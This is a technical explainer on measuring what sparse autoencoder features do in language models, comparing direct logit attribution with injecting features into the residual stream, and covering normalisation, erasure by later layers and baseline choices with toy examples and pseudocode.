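# Measuring what sparse features do by injecting them into the residual stream, and testing the results with label permutations

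## What a sparse feature is and what it means to measure its function

A sparse feature is a unit extracted from a language model's internal activity, usually with a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. Each feature is active on only a few inputs, and researchers usually describe it by those inputs. For example, they label a feature that fires on Arabic text "Arabic text". This label doesn't describe how the feature affects the model's output. Researchers can study that effect by injection, which means adding the feature's vector to the model's internal state partway through and running the remaining layers. Another method, direct logit attribution (DLA), takes less compute and uses only the model's weights. Researchers developed these methods and their statistical tests in separate papers, and no standard protocol combines them.

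### The residual stream and the logits

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At every token position it keeps a vector that starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers from a lookup table. Each layer adds its output to this vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

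Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. Write $h_t^{\ell}$ for the stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $a_t^{\ell}$ and $m_t^{\ell}$ for what attention and the MLP add there:

$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + a_t^{\ell} + m_t^{\ell}$$

Researchers say a layer "reads from" the residual stream when it multiplies the stream by its input weights, and "writes to" the stream when it adds its output. Because layers only add to the stream, a vector that one layer writes stays in the sum to the end unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

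After the last layer $L$, the model rescales the stream (the normalisation step) and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one column per vocabulary token:

$$\pi_t = \mathrm{Norm}(h_t^{L})\, W_U$$

The entries of $\pi_t$ are the logits, one score per token, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. Only differences between logits affect these probabilities, so adding 3 to every logit doesn't change the prediction. For this reason, *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the average logit before measuring anything.

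### The sparse autoencoder

Most neurons in such a model are hard to interpret because a single neuron fires on seemingly unrelated inputs, even though neurons seem like the natural units to study. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, and that this works tolerably well as long as only a few features are active at once.

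A sparse autoencoder tries to pull the overlapping features apart. It takes the residual stream $h$ at one layer and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, and most of the $z_j$ are zero on any given input. The vector $d_j$ is the feature's decoder direction, which is what the feature contributes to the stream per unit of activation. The sum $\hat{h}$ is a reconstruction of $h$. There are many more features than dimensions, and published experiments commonly use dictionaries of 16,000 to 128,000 features.

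Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. A typical form, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Some variants achieve sparsity in other ways, such as keeping only the few largest activations.

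The model never runs the sparse autoencoder. When people say that a feature "writes" its decoder direction, they mean that the residual stream at that layer contains roughly $z_j d_j$ as one component, whichever earlier layers put it there. The error in this approximation can be large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the real activations, the model predicted text only about as well as one with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

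The scale of a feature is also ambiguous. Only the product $z_j d_j$ enters the sum, so doubling $d_j$ and halving $z_j$ gives the same reconstruction. Raw activations are therefore not comparable across features. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026), a method for finding features that shift during fine-tuning, removes this ambiguity by scaling every decoder direction to length one and moving the old length into the encoder.

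The loss above has no term for the model's output, so a direction can be in the dictionary because it helps to reconstruct $h$, even if no later layer uses it. This seems to happen in small models trained on formal languages, where *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports that most of the features had no causal effect on the computation. The paper suggests that the same would be easy to show for natural language, though it bases this on one other study in a restricted setting. It also describes well-known features that do affect the output, such as one for Arabic text in a one-layer transformer that makes Arabic output more probable when researchers force its activation high. The training objective doesn't distinguish these features from the ones that apparently have no effect.

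### Three questions about one feature

It helps to split "what is this feature?" into three questions:

1. What input activates it? The encoder settles this, together with everything the model computed before that layer.
2. What vector does it write? This is $d_j$, and anyone with the weights can read it off.
3. What does that vector change in the output? The answer depends on the layers that come after, and on the context: the prompt and the token position.

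*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as a pair, an encoder column that reads and a decoder row that writes. Either may be interpretable without the other.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature whose inputs and outputs suggest different labels. The feature activates mainly on sentences about competitive finance and business, so anyone labelling it from those sentences would write "business competition". In the model's output, though, it promotes the concept of war. Neither description would have led anyone to the other, but together they show that the feature pushes the model towards war as a metaphor in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

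A second example is odder. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show a feature in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, that activates on the word "primary". Its decoder direction, multiplied by the unembedding, also points at "primary" in various spellings. Questions one and two thus have the same answer, and it would be natural to assume that the feature makes the model say "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school". It continued as if the previous word had been "primary". The vector apparently told the later layers something about the current word, and those layers turned it into a prediction about the following one. (Personifying shorthand aside, all that happened is that a change in the stream altered what later layers added to it.)

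Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and gave each feature two scores. The input score is high when the tokens that activate a feature match the tokens its decoder direction points at, and the output score is high when amplifying the feature makes those pointed-at tokens more probable. Few features scored high on both. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero, and the pattern reversed in the last third. A feature with a near-zero output score may still affect the text, because the score only measures whether amplification promotes the tokens that the decoder direction points at. For example, the "primary" feature has an output score of about 0.000005 but visibly fills the text with "school".

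The evidence on written descriptions is similar. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on activating text were better for predicting which inputs activate a feature, while descriptions based on output effects were better, often by large margins, for picking out the text the model generates when someone amplifies the feature.

The text that activates a feature is unreliable evidence even for the first question. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which human annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. They also note that people can find plausible stories for directions chosen arbitrarily. A plausible label also doesn't show that the model uses the feature for anything.

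### Direct, indirect and total effect

Suppose that something changes the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ by a vector $\delta$, for example a multiple of $d_j$. The later layers now read a different stream, so their outputs change too. Write $\Delta a_t^k$ and $\Delta m_t^k$ for those changes. By the time the stream reaches the unembedding it has changed by

$$\Delta h_t^{L} = \delta + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \left( \Delta a_t^k + \Delta m_t^k \right)$$

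McGrath and colleagues take three kinds of effect from causal inference, and these correspond to parts of this expression. The **direct effect** is the change $\delta$ alone makes to the logits when every later layer's output stays the same. The **indirect effect** comes from the sum, which represents the influence that passes through later attention and MLP layers. The **total effect** is the change in the logits when nothing is held fixed. If the normalisation step's scale stays fixed, the logits are linear in the stream, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In a real run the scale also shifts a little, so they add up only approximately.

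DLA estimates a feature's direct effect on the output, while injection measures its total effect, which also includes indirect effects through later layers. The two can differ in size and even in sign. In a toy case from McGrath and colleagues, the output is $y = x + f(x)$, where $x$ goes straight to the output and $f$ stands for a later layer. If $f(x) = -x$, the later layer cancels $x$. Raising $x$ by one then has a direct effect of one and an indirect effect of minus one, so the total effect is zero.

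Real models contain something close to this. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family on 1,209 prompts that require factual recall. For each layer, they compared its direct effect on the model's top token with the total effect of replacing the layer's output with one from another prompt. For most prompts and layers the total effect was smaller, though they had expected it to be at least as large, since breaking a layer should also break whatever depends on it. Later attention layers made up for part of the loss, and later MLPs that had been suppressing the top token suppressed it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the loss. Early layers instead had large total effects and almost no direct effect. These results concern whole layers, and the paper leaves open whether single features provoke the same compensation.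 But a feature's decoder direction passes through the same later layers, so there's no obvious reason to expect its direct effect to be a reliable substitute for its total effect.

The clearest evidence that features can act indirectly comes from attention. An attention head weights other positions by comparing a "query" vector from one position with "key" vectors from others, and a feature's decoder direction can alter either. Liu and Deng used the weights to pick out features that should affect the next layer's queries, then removed them and measured how the attention pattern changed. Removing the chosen feature changed the pattern more than removing a matched control feature in 93–100% of pairs for queries, and in 88–98% for keys. Such a feature can have a specific function in the model even if its decoder direction doesn't correspond to any recognisable token.

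To write "an accountant", a model must choose "an" before "accountant" appears. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale (2026)* finds features for the planned noun that affect this choice. When the researchers amplified those features and froze all the others, the direct effect alone could not account for the importance of those features. Part of their influence apparently runs through later features that promote "a" or "an".

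Whether a feature can affect logits directly also depends on its position. Only attention carries information between positions, so a feature at an earlier token than the one whose logits are being read can affect those logits only indirectly.

### Why the next-token logits

From here on, a feature's "function" means its effect on the logits for the next token. We measure this effect as the logit shift, which is the logits after an intervention minus the logits without it, in the same context. The reasons for this choice are mostly practical. A single pass through the model yields every logit without sampling any text. Every feature gets one number per vocabulary token, so features can be compared, and DLA produces a list of the same form. The alternative is to let the model write and then judge the result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did this with continuations of up to 25 tokens and a second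 language model as the judge. Their method is closer to what users care about, but it adds the judge's mistakes to the measurement.

Measuring a feature's function only by its effect on the next token can miss part of what the feature does. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) defines planning through features whose decoder direction points at a later token and which also influence the tokens before it. A next-token measurement on such a feature can detect the change in an article or a preposition but miss the word that the change was preparing for. A feature that draws later attention to its position may barely change the logits there but still affect the output ten tokens later. Some effects only appear in behaviour over a whole answer.

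The shift also depends on the context, not only on the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work on steering, which means pushing the model's activations along a chosen direction. In that work, the effects of steering varied between inputs and were sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Testing a feature on one prompt is therefore a poor way to determine what it does.

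Testing 16,000 features at the 5% level will produce about 800 false positives if none of them has the property being tested. Any two groups of features will also differ somewhat in their average shifts. A permutation test, which reassigns the group labels at random, can show whether an observed difference is larger than chance would usually produce.

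## Direct logit attribution: the measure taken from the weights

Direct logit attribution multiplies a feature's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, giving one number per vocabulary token. This works because the final residual stream is a sum, so each term contributes separately to the logits.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, derive this for attention heads, and the same steps work for a sparse feature. Start with the stream after the autoencoder's layer $\ell$ and add everything the later layers write:

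$$h_t^{L} = h_t^{\ell} + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \left( a_t^k + m_t^k \right)$$

The sparse autoencoder splits the first term further, where $e_t$ is whatever it fails to reconstruct:

$$h_t^{\ell} = \sum_j z_j d_j + b_{\text{dec}} + e_t$$

Ignore the final normalisation for a moment and multiply by $W_U$. Each term of the sum gets multiplied separately:

$$\pi_t = \sum_j z_j\, d_j W_U + \left( b_{\text{dec}} + e_t \right) W_U + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} \left( a_t^k + m_t^k \right) W_U$$

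Feature $j$ contributes $z_j\, d_j W_U$ to the logits. If $u_y$ is the column of $W_U$ for token $y$, the feature adds $z_j\,(d_j \cdot u_y)$ to that token's logit, or $d_j \cdot u_y$ per unit of activation. The per-unit value depends only on the weights, so it is the same in every context. Researchers usually sort the tokens by this value and look at the top ten or so. One matrix product gives the values for every feature in a dictionary.

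Only differences between logits matter, so it makes sense to first subtract the average column of $W_U$ from each $u_y$, as *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) does.

The equation is exact, but the last sum contains the outputs of layers whose input included $z_j d_j$. DLA attributes the feature's influence on those outputs to the later layers, so it captures only the direct effect. If the feature is in the stream after the last layer, it has no later layers to influence, and DLA differs from the total effect only because of the normalisation.

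### The final normalisation

Most language models apply LayerNorm or a simpler variant, RMSNorm, just before the unembedding. For a stream $x$ with $n$ entries, LayerNorm computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i (x_i - \mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

It does this in four steps:

1. Subtract the mean $\mu$ of the entries.
2. Divide by their standard deviation $\sigma$ (the tiny $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero).
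3. Multiply each entry by a learned weight from $\gamma$.
4. Add a learned vector $\beta$.

RMSNorm does not subtract the mean. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that $\mu$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ cause no trouble, because one can fold them into the neighbouring weights. The division by $\sigma$ can't be folded in this way, because the model computes $\sigma$ from the whole stream. Every feature, attention head and MLP therefore affects $\sigma$, and through it every logit.

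A small example shows how DLA can mislead. Take a stream with two entries, $(7, 1)$, and an RMSNorm with no learned weights. The root mean square is $\sqrt{(49+1)/2} = 5$. Suppose that token A's logit is the first normalised entry and token B's is minus that entry, so the logits are 1.4 and −1.4, and A's probability is about 94%. Then add the vector $(0, 6)$. The unembedding does not use the second entry, so the vector's DLA is zero for both tokens. But the root mean square rises to 7, the logits shrink to 1 and −1, and A's probability falls to about 88%.

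Real models contain neurons that work this way. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium with a large output vector and almost no direct effect on the logits. Activating it makes the normalisation scale much larger, which flattens the predicted distribution. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that such neurons write almost exclusively to dimensions that have almost no influence on any logit. In GPT-2, these are roughly a dozen of the 768 dimensions that the unembedding turns into 50,257 logits.

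Some sparse features also point into this region. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that they make up about 0.4% of a dictionary for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of these are not very sparse, since they are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Their decoder directions mostly promote junk tokens that the model rarely saw in training. Yet removing one of them, number 14325, changed the entropy of the output (how spread out the prediction is) far more than removing a random feature did. When the researchers repeated the removal with the normalisation scale held constant, much of the effect disappeared, so DLA would miss that part.

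### Two ways to handle the scale

The usual remedy is to freeze the scale: run the model once on a prompt, record $\sigma$, and treat it as a constant when computing each feature's share. This makes the logits an exact sum again, at the price of needing a prompt. What it leaves out is easiest to see for RMSNorm. Let $\rho$ be the root mean square of the final stream $h$, with $\gamma$ folded into $u_y$. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the stream changes token $y$'s logit by approximately

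$$\Delta \pi_y \approx \frac{\delta \cdot u_y}{\rho} - \frac{\delta \cdot h}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\, \pi_y$$

The first term is DLA with a frozen scale. The second term scales all logits by the same percentage, and freezing the scale omits it. Both terms are proportional to $\delta$, so the relative error doesn't vanish for small features. To this order, the error is zero if the feature's direction is perpendicular to the stream.

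Baroni and colleagues measured the error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared frozen-scale DLA with the exact direct effect, which they obtained by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalisation. The average error was 49% of the average size of the effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. They also fine-tuned a copy of the model with constants in place of all the scales, where the error was necessarily zero.

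The 49% error may be less serious than it looks, because it is for whole heads and for the logit of the correct token alone. If the logits weren't centred first, part of the error may be a shift common to all tokens, which doesn't affect the prediction. The pattern across components may also be more accurate than the sizes. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared its projections onto the unembedding with direct effects measured by intervention, and they differed only in magnitude. I would therefore trust frozen-scale DLA more for which tokens a feature promotes than for how strongly it promotes them.

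The other remedy avoids prompts altogether. Liu and Deng apply the final normalisation to the decoder direction alone, as though it were the entire stream, and then multiply by the unembedding:

$$\mathrm{FinalNorm}(d_j)\, W_U$$

With RMSNorm, normalising a feature's direction on its own divides every value in the feature's token list by the same positive number. Freezing the scale divides them all by a different positive number, so the two remedies rank the feature's tokens identically. They can disagree in comparisons between features, because normalising each direction separately removes differences in length. If all decoder directions already have length one, the remedies agree there too, because normalising multiplies every feature's list by the same constant.

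Liu and Deng acknowledge that this is an approximation, and they checked whether it changes how features rank. They tested this on attention scores, which they compute from decoder directions with the same kind of shortcut. For 128 attention heads in eight layers of Gemma-2-9B, they ranked the features by normalised and unnormalised score and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, where 1 means identical order. The layer averages ranged from 0.902 to 0.985 for queries and from 0.876 to 0.980 for keys.

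So the choice between these two shortcuts makes little difference to the ordering. But neither shortcut uses the scale from a real run. Liu and Deng left that out deliberately, because it would require running the model over a corpus, and their method is meant to work without one. The check also provides no direct evidence about logits, and it doesn't show how close either shortcut comes to the normalisation in context.

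### A toy model

To keep the normalisation out of the way, the later sections use a toy model without it. The residual stream has three entries, $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$, and there are two tokens. Token A's logit is $h_1$ and token B's logit is $h_2$, so the unembedding ignores $h_3$:

$$W_U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Between the feature's layer and the output there is one neuron. It reads $h_3$ and adds to $h_2$:

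$$h_2 \leftarrow h_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_3 - 1)$$

The neuron does nothing until $h_3$ exceeds 1. After that, each further unit of $h_3$ adds 2 to B's logit.

Feature $f$ has the decoder direction $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, which has length one because $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. Its DLA per unit of activation is

$$(0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8)\, W_U = (0.6,\ 0)$$

This gives 0.6 for A and 0 for B, so by DLA $f$ is an A feature. But most of its length lies along $h_3$, and that part contributes nothing to the calculation, even though it's the part the neuron responds to. In the next section, we inject $f$ and include the neuron's response.

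### What DLA leaves out

The first omission is that later layers can read a direction and write something else, as the toy neuron illustrates. The "primary" feature in Gemma 2, which made the model write "school", seems to be a real example of this.

Later layers can also erase what an earlier layer wrote. DLA still counts the written vector in full and assigns the cancellation to the layers that erased it.

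Third, DLA holds all attention patterns fixed, so it misses features that act by changing those patterns, as well as any effect on later tokens.

Gema and colleagues discuss a partial correction, the tuned lens, which is a linear map (plus a constant) for each layer, trained so that the mapped stream predicts the model's real output. This map can account for later processing that is roughly linear. On Gemma-3-27B, it revealed two attention heads in layer 11 that the plain projection had ranked too low to notice. But it can't represent a threshold. In the toy model, a linear map from $h_3$ to B's logit must give the same effect per unit above and below 1, whereas the neuron has no effect below 1.

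### Erasure in a four-layer model

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) showed in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* that erasure can make DLA misleading. They studied GELU-4L, a four-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, and focused on L0H2, an attention head in its first layer.

They first measured how much of the head's output remained in the stream at later points, using the projection ratio, $a \cdot b / \lVert b \rVert^2$, which is 1 when the stream $a$ contains all of the head's output $b$ and 0 when it contains none. On 300 random samples from the training data, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the first two layers, then fell to 0.12 after the attention step of the third layer (layer 2, counting from zero). Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2's output and together removed about 91% of it.

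To test whether the six heads would write that vector regardless of L0H2, the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from those heads' value inputs and left everything else unchanged. The heads mostly stopped erasing, and the ratio stayed at 0.91.

DLA is misleading when some heads erase another head's output. Janiak and colleagues used it to measure how much L0H2 and the erasing heads each contributed to the logit difference between the model's two most probable next tokens at each position. The two contributions were strongly anticorrelated ($r = -0.70$), and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

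Next the researchers built prompts to exploit this problem. L0H2's output happens to point towards a few tokens, including "bottom", so they wrote a prompt that "bottom" naturally completes, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model does predict "bottom", and L0H2 has a high DLA for "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times over, its DLA barely changed, so the head wasn't using the prompt to favour "bottom". Three other prompts gave the same result. Other heads with high DLA on these prompts lost much of it when their input was replaced, as one would expect if they were using the prompt.

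This is one head in one very small model, and the researchers chose it because the effect was so clear. They recommend trying prompts with different correct answers and also using activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run into another and measures how the output changes. The lesson applies fairly directly to features, since a dictionary trained on the stream before layer 2 would have to reconstruct L0H2's output vector. A feature for that vector would presumably get a high DLA for "bottom", although most of the vector never reaches the unembedding.

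Oskin trained a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small and measured how much of a vector's direction remained at the output after it was written into the residual stream. About a tenth remained when the vector was written before the second layer, and up to eight tenths when it was written in the last third of the model. This suggests that DLA should be least reliable for early layers, though the figures come from a single-author preprint on one small model.

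Cancellation also inflates the number of components that seem to matter. In the 18 models Oskin examined, the contributions pushing away from the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution towards it. A single prediction appears to depend on thousands of components or more when they are counted by the absolute size of their contributions, but only dozens when they are measured against the net contribution. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) reports a related problem in transformers that fit formulas to data, where sets of components chosen by DLA were consistently larger than sets chosen by patching. The paper admits that the cut-off for inclusion in that comparison was arbitrary.

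### Retrieval heads that patching did not confirm

Gema and colleagues provide a more recent comparison, in much larger models. They looked for retrieval heads, the attention heads that fetch an answer from earlier in a long prompt. Their test hides one relevant fact in a long text and uses a question that shares no wording with it. A head might need to attend to "Eiffel Tower" but promote "Yuki", a person's name. They therefore scored each head by projecting its output onto the answer token's column of the unembedding, and compared the contribution from the relevant passage with the contribution from the rest of the text. This is DLA applied to heads, without the normalisation.

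The measure worked well for finding a group of heads. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 heads lowered the answer score (ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer) from 0.401 to zero, while disabling random heads left it at 0.358 or above. But a large projection alone wasn't enough to identify heads that mattered. Some heads also wrote strongly towards the answer, but mostly from irrelevant parts of the text, and disabling them had little effect.

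The projection agrees less well with patching on individual heads. To patch a head in Qwen3-8B or Gemma-3-12B, the researchers ran the model with and without the relevant fact, copied the head's activation from the first run into the second, and measured how much the correct answer gained on its strongest rival. Both methods favoured late layers, but their top tens shared only two heads for Qwen3-8B and three for Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma-3-12B, the projection also gave high scores to several heads in layer 0, the first layer, that patching did not identify.

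Gema and colleagues offer two explanations for the layer-0 scores and can't decide between them. The scores may be an artefact, because these heads write before any other layer has run and later layers may cancel or transform what they write. Alternatively, the heads may matter but have backups, so that changing one at a time shows little. McGrath and colleagues' work on compensation between layers makes the second explanation hard to dismiss. Disabling the whole top group doesn't settle the question, because that group also contains late heads. Disabling the layer-0 heads together while leaving the late ones running would help.

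## How to run an injection and record the logit shift

To write an injection as a formula, let $h$ be the residual stream at the dictionary's layer, $F$ the rest of the model from there to the logits, and $d$ the feature's decoder direction scaled to length one. The logit shift is

$$\Delta = F(h + \alpha d) - F(h)$$

The injection strength $\alpha$ sets how far the stream moves along $d$ (the next section deals with how large it should be). *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) uses the same addition to steer models in a study of sycophancy. The rest of the procedure combines choices from several papers:

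1. Choose the contexts. Each one needs a prompt, a position for the injection and a position at which to read the logits.
2. Run the model on each prompt unchanged and store the logits.
3. Run it again, and add $\alpha d$ at the exact site where the dictionary's developers trained it.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
5. Subtract the stored logits from the new ones.

```
d = W_dec[j] / norm(W_dec[j])

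for c in contexts:
    clean[c] = run(c.prompt).logits[c.read_pos]

for c in contexts:
    def edit(h):                  # h: stream at the site, all positions
        h[c.inject_pos] += alpha * d
        return h
    new = run(c.prompt, at=site, apply=edit).logits[c.read_pos]
    shift[j, c] = new - clean[c]
```

The clean logits don't depend on the feature, so one clean run per context is enough for the whole dictionary. Injecting 16,000 features into 20 contexts takes 320,000 further runs, but each can start from the injection site because the injection doesn't change the output of the layers before it.

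### The toy model at α = 2

Injecting $f$ into the toy model at $\alpha = 2$ adds $(1.2, 0, 1.6)$ to the stream. The first component adds 1.2 directly to A's logit, and the neuron adds $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_3 - 1)$ to B's.

At $h = (0, 0, 0.5)$, the neuron is off and both logits are 0. The injection raises $h_3$ to 2.1, so the neuron adds $2 \times 1.1 = 2.2$ to logit B.

If we start from $h = (0, 0, 2)$, the neuron is already on and B's logit is 2. The injection raises $h_3$ to 3.6, so the neuron adds 5.2, which is 3.2 more than before the injection.

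| | Shift for A | Shift for B |
|---|---|---|
| Injection from $h = (0, 0, 0.5)$ | +1.2 | +2.2 |
| Injection from $h = (0, 0, 2)$ | +1.2 | +3.2 |
| DLA, either context | +1.2 | 0 |

Direct logit attribution (DLA) correctly measures the effect on A, which $f$ affects directly, but misses the whole effect on B. The effect on B also depends on the context, because in the first context the neuron starts below its threshold and part of the injection only brings it up to that threshold.

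### The site and the position

The direction $d$ only has its intended meaning at the site where the dictionary learned it. One published dictionary for GPT-2 Small was trained on `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, the stream just before layer 8. This is the same vector as the stream just after layer 7, so it's easy to be off by one. The code won't raise an error if the layer is wrong, because the stream has the same number of entries at every layer. In the toy model, an injection placed after the neuron would give A +1.2 and B 0, which is exactly the DLA result and could be mistaken for evidence that DLA is accurate.

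The dictionary should also have been trained on activations from the model being steered. This isn't always possible. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered three chat models, but for two of them they used dictionaries trained on the base models, before assistant training. The directions may still work in the chat models, but that's an extra assumption.

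The next choice is whether to inject at one position or at all of them. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add the direction at every position, including the chat template's tokens and each token that the model generates. This suits steering, which aims to change a whole answer, but it has two drawbacks for measuring one feature's function. First, a sparse feature is normally active at few positions, so injecting it everywhere creates a state that doesn't occur in ordinary use. Second, the shift combines the effect at the position being read with effects that attention carries from every earlier position.

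With a fixed $\alpha$, the injection's size relative to the residual stream also varies across token positions. In Qwen3-1.7B, the stream's average norm was 1,577 over the prompt but about 840 over the generated text, so the same injection was nearly twice as large relative to the stream in the generated text.

Injecting at one position avoids both drawbacks, and the obvious place to read the logits is that same position. However, this misses features that work by making later positions attend to the position where they are active. Reading the logits at later positions, without moving the injection, can catch those features. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) takes this approach with removal instead of injection. It zeroes a feature at the token where the feature is most active and measures how the predictions change at later positions,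 in a window of ten tokens.

One position to leave out is the beginning-of-sequence token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) discarded Gemma's activations at that token in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* because they had learned that the dictionaries weren't trained on it.

### Active or neutral contexts

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, intervene in texts where the feature already fires, by default at the token where it fires most strongly. They use at most five prompts per feature. Their aim is to link what triggers a feature to what it then promotes, and for that aim the triggering text is the right place to look. They judged that 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions at both ends had inputs and outputs that differ in meaning. (Two human annotators agreed on this kind of label only 70% of the time, so the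 exact share is soft.)

The alternative is to use the same neutral prompt for every feature. Arad and colleagues use "In my experience," for this. The whole dictionary then needs only one clean run and no corpus search for activating text, and a difference between two features can't come from a difference in prompts.

When the feature is already active in a context, injection measures the effect of increasing it. The surrounding text is what the later layers normally process along with this feature, but the effect may already be close to its maximum. In a neutral context, injection measures the effect of introducing the feature where it was absent. The injection may then fail to reach a threshold that it would have reached with the usual text, and a feature that controls where attention goes may have no relevant tokens to direct it to. It makes sense to run injections in both kinds of context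 and keep the results separate until there's a reason to average them.

### The baseline

The formula subtracts $F(h)$, the logits from the original stream. Some experiments use the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{h}$ instead. Either works if both runs use the same one:

$$F(h + \alpha d) - F(h) \qquad \text{or} \qquad F(\hat{h} + \alpha d) - F(\hat{h})$$

The trouble starts when they differ. This happens easily, because a natural way to change a feature is to encode $h$, edit $z_j$, decode the result and put it back into the model. The edited run then starts from $\hat{h}$, and if the clean run started from $h$, the difference is

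$$F(\hat{h} + \alpha d) - F(h) = \left[ F(\hat{h} + \alpha d) - F(\hat{h}) \right] + \left[ F(\hat{h}) - F(h) \right]$$

The second bracket is the effect of replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction. It does not depend on feature $j$ and is present even at $\alpha = 0$.

Suppose the true stream in the toy model is $(0, 0, 2)$ and a poor dictionary reconstructs it as $(0, 0, 0.5)$. At $\alpha = 2$, the shift in B is +3.2 with the original baseline, +2.2 with the reconstruction baseline, and +0.2 with the mismatched comparison. The mismatched shift is so small because the poor reconstruction switches the neuron off and lowers B by 2. At $\alpha = 0$, the mismatched comparison gives a shift of −2, so the feature appears to suppress B even though it wasn't injected.

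This reconstruction error can be large in real models. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed an earlier finding that replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction changes the predictions significantly more than moving it the same distance in a uniformly random direction. The gap mostly disappeared when the random directions better resembled real activations, though the reduction varied by layer. So the reconstruction error may not be unusually harmful, but it still changes the output about as much as a realistic disturbance of the same size.

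The output score of Arad and colleagues, as written, has this mismatch. They decode the edited activations without restoring the reconstruction error, then compare the result with the unmodified model. Their injections are ten times the strongest activation in the context, so the feature's effect may well be much larger than the error's, but a score near zero is harder to interpret. The same concern applies to *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* if its comparison run kept the original stream, as the description suggests. That study dropped features whose removal had no substantial effect and kept 14,565 of 16,384. Some of the features it kept could have passed because of the reconstruction error alone.

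*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* avoids the problem by starting both runs from the reconstruction, so that they differ only in whether the feature is present. Adding or subtracting the direction on the original stream has the same advantage, and it also leaves the model in a state that it really reaches. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) takes this route: it subtracts the chosen features' contributions directly from the original stream, which keeps everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Code that has to go through the decoder can get the same result by adding the error back:

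$$(\hat{h} + \alpha d) + (h - \hat{h}) = h + \alpha d$$

The original stream is therefore the better default for measuring what a feature does to the model. The reconstruction baseline is suited to studying the model with the dictionary spliced in.

### Logits, log-probabilities or KL divergence

Raw logits keep the most information and are in the same units as DLA. Gemma 2 passes its final logits through a soft cap, a function that limits how large they can get. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reads the logits before this cap, while they are still linear in the normalised final stream.

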